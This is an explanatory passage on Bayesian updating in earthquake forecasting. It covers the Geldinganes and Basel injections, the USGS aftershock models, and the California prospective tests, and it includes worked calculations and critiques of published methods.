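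*Soft stimulation treatment of geothermal well RV-43* (Hofmann, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) reports that the company injected more than 20,000 cubic metres and recorded only 70 quakes. The largest had a magnitude of −0.01, far too small for anyone to feel. That is just below the range from the 13 past injections and well below the range from the simulations, which was narrower and so looked more informative. One well is not enough to show which model is better.

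After four days of pumping, the updated estimate of the risk of death was about 100 times lower than before. Its uncertainty had not shrunk much, because so few quakes had occurred. The small number of quakes may also be weaker evidence about the deep rock than the volume of water suggests. Hofmann and colleagues found a leak in the well's casing at a depth of 230 to 400 metres, and estimate that it could take about two thirds of the flow when the whole well was open. Almost 15,000 cubic metres went in while the whole well was open, without a detected quake. All 70 quakes came during a later stage, when 4,731 cubic metres went mostly into the target zone near the bottom of the well.

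## Whether updating during an event sequence improves short-term forecasts

At Geldinganes, four days of pumping with few quakes cut the estimated risk of death about a hundredfold. This is an example of online updating, in which forecasters recompute the posterior and the forecast as each new observation arrives. A simpler approach is to keep the original forecast, or to refit the model to the latest data and plug in the new estimate. Bayesian updating is worthwhile only if it forecasts better than both.

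### The first few events

Take the new site again, with a gamma prior worth two quakes in ten days. If N quakes occur in the first five days, the posterior has shape 2 + N and rate 15 days, and the chance of at least one quake in the next five days is

1 − (15/20)^(2+N)

The plug-in forecast uses N/5 quakes a day, which gives a chance of 1 − e^(−N).

| Quakes in the first five days | Prior, never updated | Bayesian | Plug-in |
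|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| 1 | 56% | 58% | 63% |
| 3 | 56% | 76% | 95% |

The first quake raises the Bayesian forecast by 14 percentage points and the plug-in forecast by 63. If sites vary as the prior describes, the plug-in forecast changes too much. About 44 percent of sites would have no quake in the first five days, so their plug-in forecast would be zero, but 44 percent of those would have a quake in the next five days. The plug-in forecast would therefore miss a quake in this way at roughly one site in five.

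The two forecasts converge as data accumulate, because the prior keeps the same weight, equivalent to two quakes in ten days, however long the record grows. If quakes keep coming at 0.6 a day, the Bayesian chance of at least one in the next five days is 92 percent after 50 days and 94.7 percent after 500, compared with 95.0 percent for the plug-in forecast. The posterior also narrows, with its standard deviation falling from 45 percent of the mean after three quakes to 6 percent after 300, so averaging over it becomes almost the same as using a single rate. Any advantage of Bayesian updating over refitting should therefore appear early in a sequence, or in forecasts that cover a period much longer than the record.

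### Replaying Basel

Broccardo and colleagues replayed the 2006 injection at Basel as if it were happening live. In their model, the rate of quakes follows the flow of water and then decays after shut-in. The replay covers 12 days and quakes above magnitude 0.8. At each step, the model forecast the next four hours from only the quakes recorded so far and the planned flow.

During an injection, nobody knows when the operator will close the well. The researchers therefore updated the parameters with a partial likelihood, which covers only the injection up to the present. If k = 10^(a_fb − b m₀) is the number of quakes per cubic metre and V is the volume injected so far, the partial likelihood is

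L(θ) = kᴺ e^(−kV) × [q(t₁) f(m₁ | b) × … × q(t_N) f(m_N | b)]

The first part has the same form as the likelihood in the gamma example, with cubic metres instead of days. The magnitudes provide the information about b.

The estimates of the model's three parameters updated at very different speeds. The estimate of the activation feedback, a_fb, settled soon after injection began, while that of the b-value kept changing until injection ended. The estimate of the relaxation time, τ, did not change until then, because τ does not appear in the partial likelihood.

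A rough calculation shows why the first two differ. Suppose the network has recorded 100 quakes and b is 1.5. The count determines log₁₀ k to within about 0.04, and the magnitudes determine b to within 0.15. Since a_fb equals log₁₀ k + 0.8b, its error is about 0.13, which is small compared with its range of 2.5 across the six past experiments. The error in b is half the standard deviation of b across those experiments, so b still looks uncertain.

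The late start in estimating τ matters because the largest Basel quake struck about five hours after the well closed. In the six experiments, fitted values of τ range from 0.02 to 13.7 days. For the same rate at shut-in, the longest τ implies about eight times as many quakes as the shortest in the first four hours, but about 600 times as many in the first 30 days. Four-hour forecasts are therefore a lenient test of the model's estimate of the decay.

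### The largest quake in the next four hours

A forecast of the largest magnitude combines the count with the Gutenberg–Richter law. Let Λₕ(θ) be the expected number of quakes in the next h hours, and s(m | b) the share of them above magnitude m. The largest quake exceeds m if at least one quake does, so averaging that chance over the joint posterior gives

P(largest > m | data) = 1 − ∫ e^(−Λₕ(θ) s(m | b)) f(θ | data) dθ

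*Testing the forecasting skills of aftershock models using a Bayesian framework* (2023) uses a formula of this kind for aftershocks.

The version that Broccardo and colleagues print differs in two ways, the first of which is a misprint. The formula should contain the probability that all n quakes stay below m, but it has the probability that all of them exceed m. If two quakes are expected and one in 100 exceeds m, the chance of at least one such quake is 2 percent, but the printed formula gives 86 percent. An error that large would have been obvious in the graphs, so the researchers presumably calculated with the right term.

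The printed formula also averages the count over all the parameters and then averages over b separately, as if b had no effect on the count. This can matter before pumping starts. Suppose a_fb is known and b is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.4. The lower value implies more quakes above magnitude 0.8, say 30 instead of 10, and a larger share of those above magnitude 3, one in 58 instead of one in 1,200. The correct chance of at least one quake above magnitude 3 is 21 percent. Separate averaging gives 15 percent because half its weight goes to impossible pairs, such as 30 quakes with the higher b.

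The error shrinks once earthquakes are recorded, because they determine the expected count almost regardless of b. This holds even though a_fb and b are then strongly correlated.

Broccardo and colleagues report an asymmetric range for the largest magnitude, with a 5 percent chance of a value below the range and a 0.1 percent chance of one above it. The range was wide at first because b was uncertain, and it narrowed as the posterior moved towards higher values of b. After shut-in it stayed wide for a couple of days, which they attribute to τ. They note that the largest quake has come after shut-in at several sites, and that their model has no physical mechanism for this. The model allowed for a large late quake only because the rate at which activity would die away was still uncertain.

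### How hard a test Basel was

Broccardo and colleagues conclude that the model accurately predicted the number and maximum size of quakes. They support this with graphs but give no hit rate or score. Twelve days contain only 72 separate four-hour periods, far too few to check an upper limit that quakes should exceed once in 1,000 periods. If quakes exceeded the limit ten times as often, there would still be about an even chance of no quake exceeding it in 72 periods.

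The prior also had an advantage that a real forecaster would not have had, because it was based partly on the Basel experiment itself. In Mignan and colleagues' estimates for the other experiments, with paired stages averaged, the b-values have a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so Basel's 1.58 lies almost five standard deviations above the mean. The central values of a prior built without Basel would have implied about one thirtieth as many quakes above magnitude 0.8 as the fitted model gives.

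With a normal prior of this kind, the estimate of activation, a_fb, would have adjusted quickly to the data. After 100 quakes, the prior would have only about 4 percent of the weight in that estimate. But it would still have more than half the weight in the estimate of b, which would be about 1.2. The forecast would then contain about seven times as many quakes above magnitude 3 as a forecast with Basel's own b-value.

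Broccardo and colleagues also did not score a plug-in forecast refitted every four hours, so the replay cannot show that the Bayesian forecast was better. On the full record, the curves from all four ways of fitting the rate overlapped. The fitted values imply roughly 800 quakes above magnitude 0.8 during the injection, enough data for the methods to give similar counts. A fair comparison would focus on the first hours of pumping and the first hours after shut-in, and would leave Basel out of the prior.

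### How the US Geological Survey updates aftershock forecasts

Aftershock forecasts can be tested more often, because large earthquakes happen every year and each starts a new sequence. The US Geological Survey (USGS) publishes forecasts for the next day, week, month and year after earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in the contiguous United States, and magnitude 5 or more in other US states and territories.

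The simpler of its two models dates from 1989 and is the work of Reasenberg and Jones. At time T after a mainshock of magnitude M_main, the rate of aftershocks of magnitude M or more is

R = 10^(a + b(M_main − M)) × (T + c)^(−p)

The number a measures how productive the sequence is, p sets how fast it decays, and c is the short delay before the decay begins. With p near one, the first day has about ten times as many aftershocks as the tenth.

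The USGS description of the method gives three ways to obtain a distribution for a:

- The generic version uses a normal distribution fitted to past sequences in similar tectonic settings.
- The sequence-specific version uses the likelihood of the aftershocks so far, scaled to add up to one.
- The Bayesian version multiplies the generic distribution by that likelihood and rescales the result.

In each version, the agency calculates a Poisson distribution for every candidate value of a and then averages these distributions, which is the correct order. The agency normally keeps b, c and p fixed because fitting more than one parameter to a single sequence can be unstable.

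All three versions average over parameter values instead of plugging in a single estimate. The sequence-specific version is equivalent to a Bayesian forecast with a uniform prior on a, so comparing it with the Bayesian version tests the effect of the regional prior, not the averaging.

The agency generally prefers the Bayesian version, arguing that the sequence-specific one ignores how much past sequences varied and may therefore understate the uncertainty. This argument is not quite convincing, because multiplying a likelihood by a normal prior usually narrows the distribution of the parameter *a*. A better reason is that the prior keeps the forecast near the regional average until there is enough data to justify moving it. The prior also helps when a sequence has had no aftershocks yet. All very low values of *a* fit such a record about equally well, so without a prior the forecast depends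 on the lowest value the analyst includes.

The regional prior loses influence quickly as aftershocks accumulate. Suppose the productivity parameter a varies between sequences with a standard deviation of 0.4, so that a sequence one standard deviation from the mean is about 2.5 times more or less productive than average. The prior then has about half the weight in the estimate of a after one aftershock, a tenth after ten and 1 percent after 100. USGS (2021) lists generic forecasts for the first two hours and Bayesian forecasts starting at four hours.

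### Where the regional priors come from

Page, van der Elst and colleagues (2016), in *Three ingredients for improved global aftershock forecasts*, grouped past sequences by tectonic region and found that average aftershock productivity differs almost tenfold between regions. A worldwide average would therefore have been a poor starting point in many places, as would the Californian values the agency had sometimes used abroad.

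A forecast also needs an estimate of how much sequences vary within a region. Page and colleagues developed an inverse method to estimate this and tested it on synthetic data in their *Electronic Supplement*. The agency then treats the fitted mean and spread as known. Like the Basel prior, this approach is closer to empirical Bayes than to a full three-level model, but it is based on many more events.

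Even a prior based on many sequences can be biased. Hardebeck, Llenos and colleagues (2018), in *Updated California aftershock parameters*, refitted the Californian values to sequences since 1980 and found lower average productivity than Reasenberg and Jones had. They think the main reason is probably that the earlier analysis omitted sequences with few aftershocks. They also found much higher productivity in hydrothermal areas such as Long Valley and Coso, and much lower productivity near Mendocino. Forecasts from a single statewide prior would therefore start too low in the hydrothermal areas and too high near Mendocino.

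### A direct comparison with plug-in forecasts

The agency's other model is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS, in which every earthquake can trigger aftershocks of its own. Its rate is

λ(t) = μ + K × Σ e^(α(mᵢ − m₀)) × ((t − tᵢ)/c + 1)^(−p)

where μ is a constant background rate and the sum runs over all earthquakes before time t. K and α set how many aftershocks an earthquake of a given size triggers. An ETAS forecast rises after every new earthquake even if its parameters never change, so a daily forecast can respond to events without learning anything about the parameters.

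Omi, Ogata and colleagues (2015), in *Intermediate‐term forecasting of aftershocks from an early aftershock sequence*, fitted ETAS to the first day of aftershocks and forecast the following month. They tested a forecast that used only the best-fitting parameters against a Bayesian forecast that averaged over many plausible sets, a comparison the Basel replay lacks. They scored each by the logarithm of the probability it had given to what happened, and the Bayesian forecast scored better on average.

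This is the strongest evidence here for averaging over parameters, because both forecasts used the same model and the same data. The conditions also favoured averaging, since the forecasts covered thirty days using only one day of data, and the catalogues miss many early aftershocks. Omi and colleagues explain in *Forecast uncertainty in aftershock forecasting* that plug-in forecasts give too narrow a range under these conditions and sometimes miss the observed numbers badly. The result does not show that averaging helps as much a month into a sequence, when the parameters are better known.

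Omi and colleagues did not include a frequentist bootstrap, which *Bayesian Estimation of the ETAS Model for Earthquake Occurrences* (2021) describes as requiring a lot of computation for this model. The gain therefore comes from including parameter uncertainty, and not necessarily from using Bayesian methods.

*Testing the forecasting skills of aftershock models using a Bayesian framework* compares ETAS with a simpler decay law on five sequences, forecasting a week at a time. ETAS performed well more consistently when each model was tested alone, but head-to-head tests did not show clearly which was better. Both forecasts average over uncertain parameters, so the study compares models, not ways of handling parameter uncertainty. The priors are centred on maximum likelihood estimates from the same training data, which uses those data twice and can make the posterior too narrow.

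### Ridgecrest and Puerto Rico

In July 2019, a magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck near Ridgecrest, California, and a magnitude 7.1 earthquake followed about 33 hours later. *Aftershock Forecasts Following the M6.4 and M7.1 Ridgecrest, California Earthquakes* (Hardebeck, Michael and Page, 2020) checked whether the agency's 95 percent ranges contained the number of aftershocks of magnitude 3 or more. The forecasts used the Reasenberg–Jones model with the newer regional priors and were updated during the sequence.

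After the first earthquake, the observed aftershock counts stayed within the forecast ranges until the second earthquake struck. The forecasts then alternated between too few and too many aftershocks, especially the one-month forecasts. The best-fitting decay parameter p also fluctuated and had not settled after four months. Hardebeck and colleagues suspect that a smooth decay is too simple for a sequence in which large aftershocks trigger aftershocks of their own. If so, updating a could not correct the shape of the decay curve, because it only moves the whole curve up or down.

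In Puerto Rico, the agency started with the simpler model after a magnitude 5.0 foreshock in December 2019. A magnitude 6.4 earthquake followed on 7 January 2020. *A Prospective Evaluation of a Publicly Released ETAS Aftershock Forecast* (van der Elst, Michael and Hardebeck, 2021) reports that the agency switched to ETAS on 11 January, when the sequence had clearly become unusually productive. The agency used ETAS for much of the long sequence.

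van der Elst, Hardebeck and Michael (2020), in *Potential Duration of Aftershocks of the 2020 Southwestern Puerto Rico Earthquake*, show how much uncertainty remained after ten days and more than 260 quakes of magnitude 3 or more. They estimated p at 0.95, with a standard error of 0.07, and ran the model with p one standard error higher and lower. The time until the yearly chance of another magnitude 6 earthquake fell below 25 percent was three months in one case and three years in the other. Even that range is optimistic, since a parameter lies more than one standard error from its estimate about a third of the time. A forecast for the next day would have differed far less between the two cases.

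*Prospective and retrospective evaluation of the U.S. Geological Survey public aftershock forecast* (van der Elst, Hardebeck and colleagues, 2022) found that in the first year the published forecasts captured both the chance of at least one aftershock of a given size and the spread in the total number, which was wider than in a Poisson distribution. *A Three-Year Update on the Performance of the USGS Aftershock Forecasts* (van der Elst, Hardebeck and Michael, 2023) reports that close to 95 percent of the observed numbers fell within the forecasts' 95 percent ranges.

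These forecasts were published before the events, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit. But they all concern one sequence, and many overlap because the agency issued month-long forecasts more often than once a month. The evaluation also found that ETAS performed substantially better in hindsight than the Reasenberg–Jones model. That supports the change of model, but a test of updating would need to compare the updated ETAS model with the same model using its original regional parameters.

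In *User-Centered Evaluation of the Performance of U.S. Geological Survey Aftershock Forecasts*, Schneider, Barall and colleagues compared Bayesian and generic forecasts on simulated sequences, ten each after mainshocks of magnitude 6, 7 and 8. The Bayesian forecasts had narrower ranges, and their whole distributions were closer to the outcomes. But when the observed number of aftershocks was above the forecast range, the Bayesian forecasts tended to underpredict it by more. For that reason, a rescue team might reasonably prefer the wider generic forecast, while an engineer waiting to inspect buildings might prefer the narrower Bayesian one.

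The simulations could understate the benefit of updating, because Schneider and colleagues gave the sequences standard parameter values and so left out the unusual sequences for which updating should help most. They could also overstate it, because the sequences came from a statistical model of the same general kind as the forecasts and had no missing early aftershocks. *Evaluating the Forecasting Performance of U.S. Geological Survey Aftershock Forecasts* (Schneider and Hardebeck, 2025) describes the ETAS system under test as a prototype that draws its first parameters from regional distributions and then updates them.

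### Eleven years of forecasts in California

The largest prospective test took place in California, where 27 models produced 51,625 next-day forecasts between August 2007 and August 2018. José Bayona and colleagues compare these forecasts with 597 earthquakes in *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*. Most of the analysis covers 21 models that forecast earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more.

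Most models kept the same parameters throughout, but all of them took account of new earthquakes at midnight, so the experiment provides good evidence about responding to recent events. Between January 2009 and September 2010, which included two large sequences, the two best models had an information gain of about 5.85 per active map cell over a forecast that never changed. Since the gain is a natural logarithm, they gave the observed pattern about 350 times as much probability per active cell. During a few months of 2012 dominated by a swarm, the best gain was only 0.81, which was not statistically significant.

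The evidence that learning parameters during a sequence improves forecasts is much weaker. One model, STEP, estimates the productivity of each sequence as aftershocks accumulate. Both STEP and an ETAS model with fixed productivity forecast too few earthquakes for two days after the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake in 2010. Over its whole period of operation, each model forecast too many. STEP forecast 398 earthquakes and 332 occurred, while ETAS forecast 678 and 579 occurred. *Evaluation of ETAS and STEP Forecasting Models for California Seismicity* also found that the two types of model performed very similarly from 2013 to 2017. However, STEP and ETAS differ in too many other ways for these comparisons to show that learning the productivity has no value.

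Prospective tests can isolate the effect of a modeling choice when two models differ only in that choice. Two of the ETAS models differed only in how they smoothed earthquake locations, and the one with finer smoothing did significantly better over three and a half years. No two models differed only in whether they updated their parameters, or only in whether they averaged over them, so the tests could not isolate the effect of either.

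Two ensembles used Bayes' rule to weight whole models by their past skill, but they did not forecast better than their best component model. Bayona and colleagues recommend choosing weights that make the combination forecast well, since the best individual models may duplicate one another. The ensembles' result concerns the weights on models, so it does not show whether updating the parameters within a model helps.

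The forecasts also gave only an expected number of earthquakes for each cell and magnitude, with no distribution for the uncertainty about it. Only two of the 21 models matched the total number of earthquakes when Bayona and colleagues assumed Poisson counts, but 20 did when they used a wider negative binomial distribution. They took that distribution's variance from the historical record, so the added uncertainty came from the testers rather than the models.

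The gamma–Poisson forecast for a new site is a negative binomial distribution, but its extra width comes from the forecaster's stated uncertainty about the rate. That uncertainty can be tested only if the forecaster submits the whole distribution in advance. Omi and colleagues called for Bayesian forecasts to be included in such tests. Simulated catalogues are one practical format for these forecasts. *Pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS forecasts during the 2019 Ridgecrest sequence* (2020) uses them instead of maps of average rates, which relaxes the Poisson assumption.

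### Parameters that drift

Bayesian updating usually treats a parameter as unknown but constant. Each new event then narrows the posterior, even if the true value has changed.

Suppose the true rate at the new site is 0.6 quakes a day for 50 days, and 30 quakes occur. The posterior mean is 0.53 a day, with a standard deviation of 0.09. The true rate then falls to 0.1 a day, and two quakes occur in the next 20 days. The posterior mean drops only to 0.43, and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.07. The true rate is now more than four standard deviations below the estimate. The forecast gives a 13 percent chance of no quake in the next five days, but the real chance is 61 percent. A plug-in forecast from the whole record would make nearly the same mistake, because it also treats old and new data alike.

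One remedy is to discount old evidence. If the forecaster multiplies both gamma parameters by 0.9 each day before adding the new data, the record has an effective length of about ten days. After the same 70 days, the estimate is 0.16 a day with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the true rate is well within the range of uncertainty. However, discounting makes the forecast less precise when the rate has not changed. At the end of the first 50 days, the standard deviation would have been 0.24 instead of 0.09.

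In Puerto Rico, the share of large events fell later in the sequence, and van der Elst and colleagues report that the model captured this only partly. Their fit after ten days assumed a b-value of 1. If b later rose to 1.2, the share of quakes above magnitude 3 that exceed magnitude 5 would fall from one in 100 to one in 250. A forecast with b fixed at 1 would then overestimate the number of quakes above magnitude 5 by a factor of 2.5, even if its total rate were exactly right.

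Apparent drift can also come from how earthquakes are recorded. Van der Elst and colleagues suggest that some of the changes in Puerto Rico may reflect changes to the seismic network and catalogue after the mainshock. Overlapping signals also hide many small aftershocks in the first hours of a sequence, so a naive fit underestimates productivity at first and then shows it rising. Discounting old data would make the forecast follow this rise, even though it reflects better detection rather than more earthquakes. Page and colleagues therefore model how the smallest detectable magnitude changes with time.

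The decay parameter at Ridgecrest may have changed because aftershocks were triggering other aftershocks, a process the model left out. Discounting would have let the forecast follow each burst after it began, while ETAS can raise the forecast as soon as a large aftershock occurs. Better physics may eventually explain more of the drift, but Hardebeck, Llenos and colleagues (2024), in *Aftershock forecasting*, conclude that models based on stress changes have so far at best matched the forecasts of simple statistical models from the 1980s.
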